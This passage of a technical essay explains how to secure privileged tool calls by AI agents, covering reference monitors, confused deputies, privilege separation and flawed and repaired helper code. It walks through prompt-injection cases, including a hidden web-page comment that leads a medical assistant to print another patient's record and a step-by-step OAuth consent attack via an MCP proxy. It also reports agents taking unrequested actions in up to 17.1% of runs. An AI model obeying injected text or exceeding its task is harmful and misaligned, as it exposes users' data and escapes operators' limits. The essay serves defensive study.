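# Securing the tool calls of AI agents that hold elevated privileges

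## What lies between a model's request and a privileged action?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model itself only produces text. To read a file, run a program or change a setting on a remote service, it writes a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor work this way, as do agents that administer servers or query company databases.

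Many of these tools can do more than whoever prompted the call is allowed to do. A support agent may be able to read every customer's record while it answers one customer. An agent that maintains a server may make a change as root, the Unix account exempt from ordinary file permissions, because of a sentence it read in a log file. Securing tool calls means deciding which program may approve such a call and what information it has when it decides, then checking that the action carried out is the one it approved. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, separates this from the question of how well the model behaves. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing limits its actions, and the surrounding software can refuse a harmful action even when an attacker has manipulated the model.

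### One call, step by step

An agent on a web server might run under an ordinary account named `agent`. Its operator wants it to edit the files in one configuration directory and to restart one service, the web application that reads those files. Both jobs need root privileges, so the agent relies on a privileged helper, a separate program that performs a few operations with rights its caller lacks. The operator might, for example, ask the agent to raise the site's upload limit.

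1. The model writes a tool call. It has already received a description of each tool as text, and it now produces a block in an agreed format, usually JSON, with the name `write_config` and two arguments: a path and the new text of the file.
2. The harness, the program that runs the model, parses the block. It checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types. At this stage any string will do for a path.
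3. The harness applies its permission rules, which allow the call, refuse it, or stop and ask the operator.
4. The wrapper, the code behind the tool's name, turns the arguments into a command, a file operation or a request to a remote service. Here it builds a command that starts the helper.
5. The helper, running as root, makes whatever checks its author gave it and writes the file. For a remote tool, a server stands in this place. Many agents find and call such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for the purpose.
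6. The harness takes the output, whether a confirmation, an error message or a file's contents, and appends it to the text that the model reads next. The model may then call `restart`.

A string in the model's request passes through several interpreters before the action runs. The parser treats it as a JSON value, the wrapper as part of a command line, and the operating system as a location on disk. A check at one stage protects the later stages only if they all interpret the string the same way. The tool's output then goes back to the model as input, no matter who wrote it.

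### Where the extra power comes from

An agent's privileges most often come from the user's own account. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* starts from the fact that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the developer who launched them. An agent can therefore read the developer's SSH keys without anyone deciding to grant it access.

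A root helper is a more deliberate arrangement. The administrator can use `sudo`, a program that lets a named account run a named command as root, or install a background service that runs as root and takes requests over a local connection. In both cases, the helper's code determines what each request can do with root's rights.

Agents in company systems often act through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. Such an account tends to hold all the rights its various jobs require, so an agent using it for one person's request also has the rights needed for everyone else's. Stored access tokens are the remaining source of elevated privileges. A token is a string that a remote service accepts as proof of permission, and the service usually cannot distinguish whether the operator, the agent or a thief presented it. According to NVIDIA's guidance, such tokens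 are often stored in plain files in the agent's workspace.

### Who can cause harm

The threat specific to agents is prompt injection, in which someone who never touches the machine writes text that the agent reads and the model treats as an instruction. NVIDIA lists the main sources of such text for coding agents: repositories, pull requests, the history of past changes, the instruction files that agents load at startup, and responses from malicious MCP servers. On the web server, an error log could carry such text, since visitors to the site can influence its contents.

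Prompt injection works because a model receives the operator's request and the contents of a log file as one run of text. Developers train models to give the operator's words more weight, which helps but does not guarantee that the model will ignore injected instructions. An attacker whose wording fails can try another, and a defense that relies on the model to notice an injection fails when the injection deceives the model. It is therefore safer to assume that some injections will succeed and to design the software that receives the model's requests to handle them. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorizing tool calls, assumes that attackers can influence which operations the agent requests, with what arguments and in what order. Its monitor should block calls that violate its policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

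Some evidence suggests that the approach works. Rashidi's survey describes the Open Agent Passport, which applies fixed rules before each tool call runs. The system's developers reported that attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, but acknowledged that this figure assumes an intact enforcement layer. The result also covers only actions the policy forbids. If the policy lets the agent edit the site's configuration, it also permits a harmful edit requested by an injected instruction.

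Other parties can cause harm without injection. Another process on the same machine, perhaps a compromised web application, can alter files while the helper is working on them. The operator of a tool server receives the arguments of every call and chooses what the server returns. Even if the operator is honest, the server can return harmful data. *Agenra* notes that a trusted retrieval tool may return text an attacker wrote, and that a compromised directory may supply a wrong address, which the monitor then follows correctly.

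The model can also make mistakes. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. An unrequested action taken through a root helper is a problem whatever its cause, which is another reason to put the limits outside the model.

### The reference monitor, and how the path measures up

The idea of a checkpoint that does not trust the program making the request is half a century old. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defenses had kept outsiders off the machine, but the study's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run arbitrary programs. An agent under prompt injection is in a similar position, because it has legitimate access but acts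 on someone else's instructions.

The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worthless. It must always be invoked. It must also be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know it works in every case.

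The report then compared a commercial operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, even while acting for a user, so the check was not always invoked. If the whole operating system counted as the monitor, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Successful break-ins had already shown that the system was not tamperproof.

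The tool-call path fares about as badly, and for similar reasons.

**Always invoked.** The harness can check every tool call, which may be enough for a tool that does one fixed thing. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that is the only proxy between the model's client and an MCP server, so every call passes through one function. This holds only if the deployment gives the agent no other route, such as a shell. NVIDIA warns that once a call starts a shell or script, the harness cannot monitor what the resulting process does. According to *Tether* (2026), existing monitors rely on structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets, and a shell command has neither.

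The check can also come too late. In versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111, code from an untrusted project could run before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Rashidi confirmed this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in the US government's vulnerability database, and Anthropic has patched it.

Several recent systems therefore move the check down to the point where a process makes a request to the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts these requests, called system calls, while a tool runs, and can block a harmful one without stopping the rest of the tool's work. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor on the host, at the only channel through which an isolated agent can affect anything. Checking at this level greatly improves coverage, but a low-level event carries less information about its purpose. *Kairos* acknowledges that whether an effect is authorized often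 depends on an intent that nobody can specify in advance.

Anderson also concluded that programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must be tamper-proof and small. The operating system waives most of its file-permission checks for root, so a root helper is part of the monitor, even if its author did not think of it that way.

A harness is often not tamper-proof, because it commonly runs under the same account as the commands it launches and may read its permission rules from files in the workspace. NVIDIA warns that an agent able to edit those files can give itself more access, and says no agent should be able to modify them, even with the user's approval. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* is safer because it runs as a separate process from the model, but two processes under one account can usually rewrite each other's files. The root helper is better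 protected. If root owns its program file, its settings and the directories that hold them, the `agent` account cannot change them.

**The component that decides whether to allow a call should be small enough to verify.** A full harness, with its parser, interface and extensions, is too large, and nobody can verify a language model in Anderson's sense. This counts against designs that let a second model decide. *Tether* reports that many production harnesses use a model to review commands. *AgentBouncer* uses one for requests that its prepared profile does not cover, then stores the verdicts for reuse, so one wrong permission can last for the rest of the run. Such a model may stop many attacks, but its test results are the only assurance that it works. *Agenra* instead checks calls with a core whose functions have machine-checked proofs. People must still trust the compiler, the descriptions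 of what each tool does and the policy, and the proofs do not make up for a rule that the policy's author forgot.

A helper of a few dozen lines can meet all three requirements as long as it is the only way to get root access, but even a helper that short can have bugs.

### A naive helper

Here is the web server's helper as a hurried administrator might write it.

```
# sudo starts this as root when the account "agent" asks

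write_config(path, text):
    if real_location(path) is not inside "/etc/site/conf.d/":
        refuse
    write_file(path, text)

restart(service):
    if service does not start with "site":
        refuse
    run_in_shell("systemctl restart " + service)
```

The code confines writes to one directory, resolves symbolic links (file-system entries that redirect to another path) before comparing locations, and limits which service the caller can name, but it still has three faults.

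The helper can identify only the calling account, `agent`. It can't determine whether the new text came from the operator's request or from an instruction in an error log. It uses root's rights in either case, and `write_config` accepts any text. The computer scientist Norm Hardy called a program that misuses its authority in this way a confused deputy. The fix is to require a specific grant for each use of root's rights, from someone entitled to give it, and to restrict what the operation can do. An attacker can do far less with a helper that only sets an upload limit within a given range than with one that writes whole files.

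`write_config` also has a check-to-use race, in which something changes between a program's check and its use. The function looks up `path` once to find its real location and again to write. Because the caller supplies the whole path, it can pass through a directory that less privileged programs can change, and the two lookups can then reach different files. The helper should instead open the file once, safely, then check and write through the resulting file descriptor, the operating system's handle to that open file.

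The fault in `restart` is that the check and the shell interpret the `service` argument differently. The check only looks at how the name begins, but the shell interprets the whole assembled line as program text, in which some characters have special meanings. A value can therefore pass the check and still contain text that the shell interprets as more than a service name. The helper doesn't need a shell here. It can check that the whole argument matches the one permitted name, then pass it directly to the service manager as a single value. Since the agent may restart only one service, it is simpler still for `restart` to take no argument.

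None of these faults requires a clever or malicious model. The misread argument and the race are old problems in privileged programs. The new risk with an agent is that strangers can influence the caller by writing text.

### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Products from large vendors also have boundary faults, as the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin showed in May 2026. Contestants attack current software on stage using previously undisclosed flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, a bug-buying program owned by the security company Trend Micro, organizes the contest. The Berlin event introduced a category for coding agents, with prizes of $40,000 each for Claude Code and Codex and $30,000 for Cursor.

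The rules in effect define a broken boundary. An entry had to begin with a resource the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository, and reach the agent through a common use of it. It had to end in arbitrary code execution and in actions outside the product's intended sandbox and permissions. A sandbox is an operating-system or virtual-machine boundary that limits what a process can reach. The targets ran in their default configuration, with default isolation on and modes that skip permission prompts off. Getting the model to say something forbidden did not count unless it crossed a security boundary.

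Eleven entries went ahead, and five of them won. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that on the first day a Compass Security team won the full $40,000 for exploiting Codex with a single flaw of the class CWE-150, which covers failures to neutralize escape or control sequences in input. This class is related to the misread argument in the naive helper, though the published result gives no detail beyond the class. Childs recorded two wins against Cursor and a second against Codex on the second day, and Childs's final tally lists a third Codex win on the last day. Five more entries were "collisions", in which the exploit worked on stage but used a flaw that the vendor or the organizer already knew about. The remaining entry, against Codex, ran out of time.

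All four entries against Anthropic's product were collisions (the second-day results name one target as Claude Desktop, while Childs's schedule lists Claude Code). A collision earns contestants less money than a win, but it is hardly better for the product's users, since the flaw was already known and the attack still worked.

The ten working exploits out of eleven show that ordinary use of all three products, in their default configurations, could end in code running outside the intended limits. Ten out of eleven is not a failure rate for coding agents, though, because the contestants picked their targets and prepared in advance. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) adds that the organizers had to be selective about whom to admit. A contest with no working exploits would not have shown much either. Anderson made this point about the Air Force's own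 penetration teams, which can reveal flaws but leave the security of a system unknown when they find none.

The technical details remain under embargo, but in general terms Trend Micro attributes the problems in all three agents to similar causes: common developer tools that have gained powerful features over the years, and agents that ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. The category returns at Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 with much the same scope, which excludes third-party MCP servers and any exploit of a product's intended functionality. An attacker who persuaded the web server's agent to make a harmful edit inside its permitted directory would therefore not have won a prize.

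## How can an agent be made to misuse authority it rightly holds?

The root helper on the web server uses root's rights for whoever sends it a request. This fault is called the confused deputy, a name that comes from the loss of a billing file at Tymshare, a company that rented time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy called his account nearly true because he had changed some inessential details.

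### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Later the staff changed the compiler to write statistics on the use of language features to a file in SYSX named STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write any file in SYSX.

The company's billing records, in a file named BILL, were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found the license and allowed the write, replacing the billing records with the debugging output.

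Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. A rule against writing to other directories would remove a useful feature. The compiler's programmers could not have excluded SYSX by name, because the name did not exist when they wrote the code. Some users might also have a legitimate reason to write there. A rule against writing to BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

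The accident required a program with a right that its user lacked, a user who could choose what the program acted on, and an operating system that applied the right automatically. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this last condition ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions work this way. To open a file, a program supplies a name but no credential, and Unix allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. The compiler's programmers meant it to use the license for statistics and the user's own rights for debugging output, but their code could not specify to the operating system which of the two it was using.

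Removing any of these conditions prevents the fault. Tymshare's engineers tried to remove the automatic use of rights by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and its user's. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of authority other than file access. The conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

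### Neither a stolen credential nor a missing check

In a confused deputy attack, the deputy still holds its credential and uses it in the normal way, whereas a thief presents a stolen credential directly, without involving the program that owned it. The owner can respond to a theft by canceling the credential and issuing a new one. Canceling a confused deputy's credential would only stop its proper work, and the replacement would be just as open to misuse.

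Unlike a system with a missing permission check, Tymshare's operating system did check permissions, but it checked the compiler's rights when it should have checked the user's. The compiler had a license for the directory, so the system was correct under its own rules to allow access, and running the same check more often would have given the same result.

### Two deputies in a row

An agent system usually contains two programs that someone can misdirect this way. The agent acts with its operator's rights but reads text from strangers. The tool server, or the root helper in the web server example, acts with its own rights but takes its arguments from the agent.

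Suppose a visitor to the website gets an instruction written to the error log. The agent reads the log, and the model writes a `write_config` call. The harness finds the call within its rules, `sudo` correctly confirms that the caller is the account `agent`, and the helper writes the file. Each program has checked the party immediately before it and found the one it expected, but none has checked the visitor, who never made a request to any of them. A privileged helper must still authenticate its caller, but doing so cannot reveal this attack.

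The agent is much harder to repair than the tool server. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could have given each a different right, but a language model has no such separation. Rashidi describes a proposal on agent identity that traces the problem to the transformer, the type of network behind these models, because it processes tool definitions and user instructions as the same kind of token. The tool server's code can enforce a rule even if an injection has manipulated the model.

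Systems with several agents contain more deputies, because an agent that lacks a certain right can ask another that has it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem and compares it with a known one on Android phones, where an app without permission to read the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app.

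### The medical assistant

Quarkslab, a security company, built a small web application to show how a tool server becomes the deputy. A patient named John Doe logs in and can ask an AI assistant about his medical history. The assistant has a tool, `get_patient_medical_history`, that takes a patient's number and fetches that patient's record. The tool uses the application's database access, which covers every patient.

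The developers first gave the model a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that described the tool but did not limit its use. John could read another patient's record by asking for it by number. They then added an instruction that the model could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when John supplied a web page presented as a report of a diabetes study, with a hidden comment that the analysis required another patient's history, the model called the tool with that patient's number and printed the record.

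The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A current model might well ignore the comment, but the tool would still return any record to any model that requested it.

In an ordinary web page, a developer would probably call this a missing permission check, and the distinction is thin here. The application did check that John had logged in. What nobody checked was whether John could use the application's access to read someone else's record. The repair takes his identity from the login session, which the model cannot change:

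```
get_my_medical_history():
    patient_id = session.user_id      # set when the patient logged in
    return fetch_record(patient_id)
```

The tool no longer takes a patient number, so an injected instruction can't supply a different one. Quarkslab also prints a version that keeps the argument and checks it against the session, but the check uses a variable that the function never defines. When Quarkslab repeated the injection against its repaired assistant, under the weaker of the two system prompts, the application refused the request.

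Some users need to choose among records. An AI assistant for doctors has to accept a patient number, and its tool should then use the doctor's session identity to look up which patients that doctor may see. The model can choose a number from that list, but it should never supply the user's identity.

### The proxy that reuses consent

This repair works because the application and the tool share a login session. But an MCP server often belongs to a different company, so the user's identity and permissions have to reach it in a token. MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. The program, called the client, sends the user's browser to the service's authorization server, which displays a consent screen. If the user agrees, that server sends the browser, with a temporary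 code, to a return address the client has registered. The client exchanges the code for an access token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this procedure can be used against the user through an MCP proxy, which is an MCP server that gives agents access to the functions of a third-party service, such as a calendar. The calendar service identifies the proxy by one fixed client ID, however many agent programs use the proxy. The proxy lets new agent programs register themselves automatically, each with its own ID and return address.

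1. The user connects an honest agent program through the proxy and agrees to the calendar service's consent screen. The service stores a cookie in the browser, which records consent for the proxy's fixed ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for this new client. The user clicks it.
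4. The proxy forwards the request under its fixed ID. The calendar service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends its own authorization code to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token that the proxy accepts, and can then use the calendar as the user.

The proxy itself issued the credential that the attacker obtained. The user had consented to one agent program, but because the proxy used a fixed ID, that consent also applied to another.

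The main remedy is for the proxy to obtain the user's consent for each client separately, before it contacts the third-party service. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and its consent page must name the client, list the permissions requested and show the return address. The proxy must also check that this address exactly matches the registered one, since a looser match could accept an attacker's variation. It links the user's approval to the later response with a random single-use value. It must not set the cookie holding this value until the user has approved, because otherwise an attacker can construct a request that bypasses the consent page.

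Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on July 28 that automatic client registration is deprecated in favor of documents in which clients publish their details. The old method will work until a later version removes it, so the attack remains relevant to any proxy that supports it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also restricts how tokens may be used. A client must state which server it wants a token for, and a server must reject any token not issued for it. A server that calls another service must obtain a separate token for that call and must not pass on the one it received. Without these rules, someone who obtained a token for one service could use it at another. The second service might also treat the token as already checked by the first, and its logs could attribute the request to the wrong program.

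A similar rule covers the identifiers a server gives out to track work between calls, such as a shopping cart number. In the current protocol, the model receives this identifier as text and sends it back as an argument. Model Context Protocol prohibits servers from treating possession of the identifier as proof of identity. The server should store the cart under both the identifier and the user's ID, and take the user's ID from the verified token. This applies Quarkslab's repair to a remote server.

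These rules establish which program is calling and which user authorized it. They do not protect against an injected instruction that causes the right agent, with a valid token, to make the call.

### Delegation that the other side can verify

A service can make better decisions if it can check that an agent is acting for someone and what that person allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions the agent is using. The design adds agent credentials to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving identity. Each credential contains the agent's and user's identities, the permissions and their limits, and a cryptographic signature that reveals any alteration.

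One example is an agent that books a flight. The user could paste a credit card number into the conversation and ask the agent to stay within a budget, but then only the model enforces the budget. With a delegation credential, the booking service keeps the card details and enforces a spending limit itself. A user could also issue separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service would refuse to let the agent use information from work documents to fill in a personal form.

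This is clearly better than giving the agent the user's password, which leaves the service unable to tell the agent from the user. It also gives a tool server a reliable way to identify the user when there is no shared session. In January 2025, South and colleagues thought MCP did too little here. At the time, it provided for communication and, optionally, access control. The token rules in the current specification address part of that criticism.

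The credential still permits a range of actions, and an injected agent can choose any of them. Some payment protocols therefore tie the user's permission to a single transaction. *Provable Authority* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses the user's authorization as a signed mandate and ties it to the transaction's contents with a hash, a short value computed from data that changes if the data does. An agent could not use a mandate for one flight to buy another. The protocol that *Provable Authority* proposes looks up the agent's authority in the same organizational record that governs human delegates, then reserves the amount against the agent's limits before issuing a single-use credential.

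Confirming each transaction works better for purchases than for file edits, because an agent may make hundreds of edits. Delegation is also harder to verify when agents hand work to other agents. According to Rashidi, the identity proposal mentioned earlier contains a formal proof that one unverifiable agent in such a chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

### The argument for capabilities

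Hardy saw the fundamental problem as the compiler drawing its authority from two sources that it could not keep separate. In his solution, programs use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and each user would give it another for the file meant for debugging output. A user without a capability for BILL could not give the compiler one, so the compiler would need no rule about BILL.

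Miller and colleagues explain why this should work in general. They begin with the fact that a deputy uses authority from more than one source, which is usually why the deputy exists.

The next premise is that a deputy can use those authorities safely only if it uses each one for its intended purpose. The compiler should use its license for statistics and its user's rights for debugging output. A program cannot do this unless it can identify which authority it is using, which rules out ambient authority.

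A program that can select which authority to use can still misuse it if names and rights arrive separately. Miller and colleagues compare this to a person who tries every key on the ring at a locked door. The person can tell the keys apart but may open the door with a key meant for something else. A program makes the same mistake if it accepts a file name from one party and then searches its own rights for one that fits.

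Capabilities remove the need to match names with rights, because a request that identifies a resource also includes the right to use it. An attacker therefore cannot cause trouble merely by naming a resource they have no right to use. This holds for the attack on BILL, but it depends on the deputy using each capability for the right purpose, and that assumption is weak for agents.

One practical objection is that nobody can take a capability back after giving it away. Miller and colleagues answer that the owner can give out a reference to an intermediary that forwards requests, and later stop the forwarding. A more serious objection is that capabilities are hard to add to an existing system. Hardy reports that systems which added them to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. He concludes that capabilities must be the foundation, but few people who deploy agents can replace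 the operating system.

They can still use the idea of capabilities in places. Miller and colleagues consider Unix file descriptors close to capabilities, because a program that receives one can use that open file without looking up its name again. The repaired medical tool also behaves much like a capability, since it identifies one patient's record and gives access to it. POSIX, the family of Unix standards, uses the word "capabilities" for a different feature, a set of broad flags. One of them lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine, so they do little to limit a helper that should change one file.

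A capability also should not be a string that the model can read. Miller and colleagues point out that a system cannot control where a capability goes if it cannot distinguish passing on a capability from passing on data. A model compromised by prompt injection could copy such a string into an email. It is safer for the harness to hold the real reference and give the model only a local label that is useless elsewhere. This is also a good reason for MCP's rule about identifiers.

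### When the model picks the wrong capability

Suppose the web server's agent holds only two capabilities, one to set the upload limit and one to restart the web application. An instruction in the error log can still cause the model to restart the application repeatedly during the busiest hour. The agent would then be using a capability the operator properly granted, but for someone else's purpose.

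Miller and colleagues concede that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, and that removing ambient authority does not guarantee that a deputy will never be confused. This is a minor limitation for a compiler, because a programmer can write code that uses each capability for its intended purpose. In an agent, the model decides what each capability is used for, and injected text can change that decision. Capabilities usefully limit what an attacker can reach through the agent, but they do not determine what the model does with the access it still has.

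Ji and colleagues define *T_q* as the minimal set of actions needed to fulfill a user's request *q*, where an action is a tool call with its arguments or a message to another agent. They count any action outside *T_q* as privilege escalation, even if the agent has permission for it. Let *P* be the set of actions that the enforcing software allows. An injected model can still take any action that is in *P* but not in *T_q*. If *P* leaves out an action in *T_q*, the agent cannot finish the job. Ideally *P* would equal *T_q*, but the definition assumes an oracle that supplies *T_q*, and the people building a defense often do not know it in advance.

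Capabilities make *P* smaller, while information-flow control makes it depend on what the agent has already read. Software outside the model labels data by its source, keeps the label on anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. Since a model's output may depend on anything in its context, the cautious approach is to treat every call made after the agent reads the error log as possibly influenced by the log. The operator could then require approval for restarts after the agent has read the log and allow them freely otherwise. This rule applies whether or not the injected instruction affected the model's output. The drawback is that a restart that was the right response to an error must also wait for approval.

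Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a system of this kind. It gives every agent, tool and searchable document collection fixed labels that describe its security properties, and records in a graph how information moves among them. Policies specify which paths through the graph are acceptable, and SEAgent applies them to allow a call, block it or ask the user. It also tracks context across rounds of conversation and between agents, so an instruction keeps its label when it is acted on in a later round or passes through a second agent.

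In the same paper, Ji and colleagues explain why they wanted fixed rules. Earlier studies had defeated machine-learning detectors by optimizing inputs against them, and had defeated defenses that rely on a second language model by compromising that model too. Ji and colleagues also ran their own smart-home test against SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to resist injections. They combined a homeowner's harmless request to read messages with a guest's instruction to open the front door, and found that the attack still worked often enough to be practical.

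SEAgent reduced attack success to 0% in its paper's security tests, which used InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two collections of attacks on agents. On separate tests of ordinary tasks, it completed about as many as an agent with no protection and rarely blocked legitimate actions in most scenarios. IsolateGPT, which isolates each tool and lets a language model plan the work, did much worse on tasks that needed several tools. Its task success rate fell by up to 34%, and it wrongly blocked up to 20% of legitimate actions. In tests with several agents, SEAgent improved their rate of reaching goals by up to 10.7% and used over 38% fewer tokens. Some of that gain may come from the way SEAgent selects the context each agent receives, since there is no obvious reason a security check would make agents more capable.

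CaMeL and FORGE pursue the same aim by different means. Ji and colleagues classify CaMeL as a design that uses isolation to control which information is accessible. Rashidi describes FORGE as expressing its policy in Datalog, a language for stating logical rules about facts. A reference monitor enforces the rules by adding checks around the program's operations, so enforcement does not depend on the model following an instruction in its prompt.

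### What a 0% attack rate is worth

The Open Agent Passport's developers also reported a perfect score under their strict policy, matching SEAgent's. A policy that refuses every call would also score 0%, so such a result is most informative alongside the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes. SEAgent's results include that share, which makes them more persuasive.

Rashidi is skeptical of this whole body of evidence. The survey says that every isolation and access-control paper it covers reports results against attacks its own authors built. When researchers instead tested denylists that developers had published on GitHub, they found most of them fragile. The survey also says that none of its five isolation papers or six access-control papers compares an isolation system with an access-control system on a shared benchmark.

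The first criticism is too broad, since SEAgent is among the systems surveyed and other researchers built InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The second needs qualifying because Ji and colleagues did compare how many tasks SEAgent and IsolateGPT, an isolation system, each completed. But they designed one of the two systems, and task completion does not show which one stops more attacks. The survey is right that an operator choosing between isolation and access control has very little evidence to use.

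The benchmarks built by others, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, appeared in 2024, well before SEAgent, so their original attacks could not have targeted its rules, while a real attacker can study the defense and try again. Even if a defense stops all of *n* independent attacks, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 1% after 300 attacks. This bound applies only to the kinds of attacks tested.

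The tests also start from an existing policy. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes the policy is correct, and that none of the papers studies what happens when the person writing it grants too much authority, either by mistake or because a narrower rule would take longer to write. In the web server example, an operator who labels the error log as trusted has switched off the protection, and no attack test of the enforcement code would reveal it.

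### Permitted actions that nobody requested

An agent can also exceed its task when no attacker is present. Rashidi reports on a study that used 500 scenarios, four agent products and six underlying models, for about 7,500 runs. The tasks were harmless, and the researchers counted how often an agent took actions the user had not requested. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which usually proceed on their own, took such actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

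When the prompt explicitly stated what the task authorized, Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs, compared with 17.1% when it did not. Rashidi suggests that the agent responds to the presence of such a statement and does not infer the limits from the task itself. A more charitable interpretation is that the statement supplies information the agent cannot get elsewhere, since people often leave the limits of a request unstated. Under either interpretation, operators should include the statement because writing it takes almost no effort. They should not treat it as a security boundary, since it is only text in the prompt and an injected instruction can contradict it.

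These extra actions fall outside *T_q*, so they count as privilege escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition. But SEAgent's threat model excludes them, because it assumes that agents exceed their task only when an adversary's input prompts them to. A rule that stops untrusted text from reaching a sensitive tool would not be triggered when the model tidies up a directory on its own initiative. Revoking permissions as soon as a subtask ends would help with some cases, but not with an extra action taken while the permission is still needed. Rashidi found no access-control paper that addresses the problem, and proposes replaying the recorded runs against SEAgent or a similar system to measure how many of the unrequested actions it would have stopped.

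## How should a wrapper around a privileged program be built?

The program behind a tool determines how much damage an unwanted call can do, whether the call comes from an injected instruction or the model's own initiative. The usual way to build such a program is privilege separation, which predates AI agents. It divides an application into a large part that runs without special rights and a small part that keeps those rights and performs a few operations on request.

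### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied the method to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to Unix machines over a network. The OpenSSH server needs root privileges throughout a session, for example to sign messages with the machine's private key and to open a terminal for the user. In earlier versions, the process that read network data held those privileges, so a bug in decoding a packet could give an attacker root access.

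In the separated version, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process that runs under a user ID nothing else uses and can see only an empty directory. The child handles all network traffic and must send the monitor a request for anything that requires root. Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker may take over the child completely and send the monitor any request. The same assumption suits an agent, although an attacker takes over an agent with text rather than through a programming error.

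Each request to the monitor carries a type number, which the monitor looks up in a short table of permitted operations. None of these operations lets the child run an arbitrary command. The permitted set changes as the login proceeds. At the start, the child may make only two kinds of request. It cannot request a password check until the monitor has validated the user's name, and it may make some requests only once. If the monitor receives an invalid request, it shuts down.

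The monitor's replies are just as narrow. The child never receives the private key. It sends the monitor a hash and gets back a signature. When the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes the child a file descriptor for it.

Adding privilege separation to OpenSSH changed about 950 of its 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Afterwards, two thirds of the code, counting libraries, ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues then reviewed known vulnerabilities, including an integer overflow in packet handling and a flaw in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Separation would have prevented each of them from giving an attacker root access. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with separation and 0.767 without it. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

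The design does not restrict what a logged-in user may do. After login, the child process has all the user's rights, and so does an attacker who controls it. Likewise, a prompt-injected agent can still do everything the `agent` account is allowed to do.

Many agents have no such division at all. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine, in which every stage of processing has the same rights on the host. (The term also has a newer use. *Twin Agent* (2026) applies it to splitting the model's work between a privileged agent that never sees untrusted text and a quarantined one that does.)

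In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built and tested a system closer to the OpenSSH design. Its agent can submit an action as a record with an operation from a fixed vocabulary, absolute paths and typed arguments. The program that approves or refuses the action then has no shell text to interpret.

### The restart operation, rewritten

The naive helper from the web server example accepted a service name, checked its prefix and passed the name to a shell. The version below accepts one fixed request. It runs as a background service because a program started by `sudo` can inherit parts of the caller's environment.

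```
# A root service listens on a local socket.
# It starts a new process to handle each connection.

handle(connection):
    if kernel_user_id(connection) != AGENT_USER_ID:
        exit
    request = read_copy(connection, at_most = 64 bytes)
    if request != "restart-site":
        exit
    lock(restart_record)
    if minutes_since(restart_record) < 5:
        reply(connection, "too soon")
        exit
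    write_current_time(restart_record)
    status = execute(
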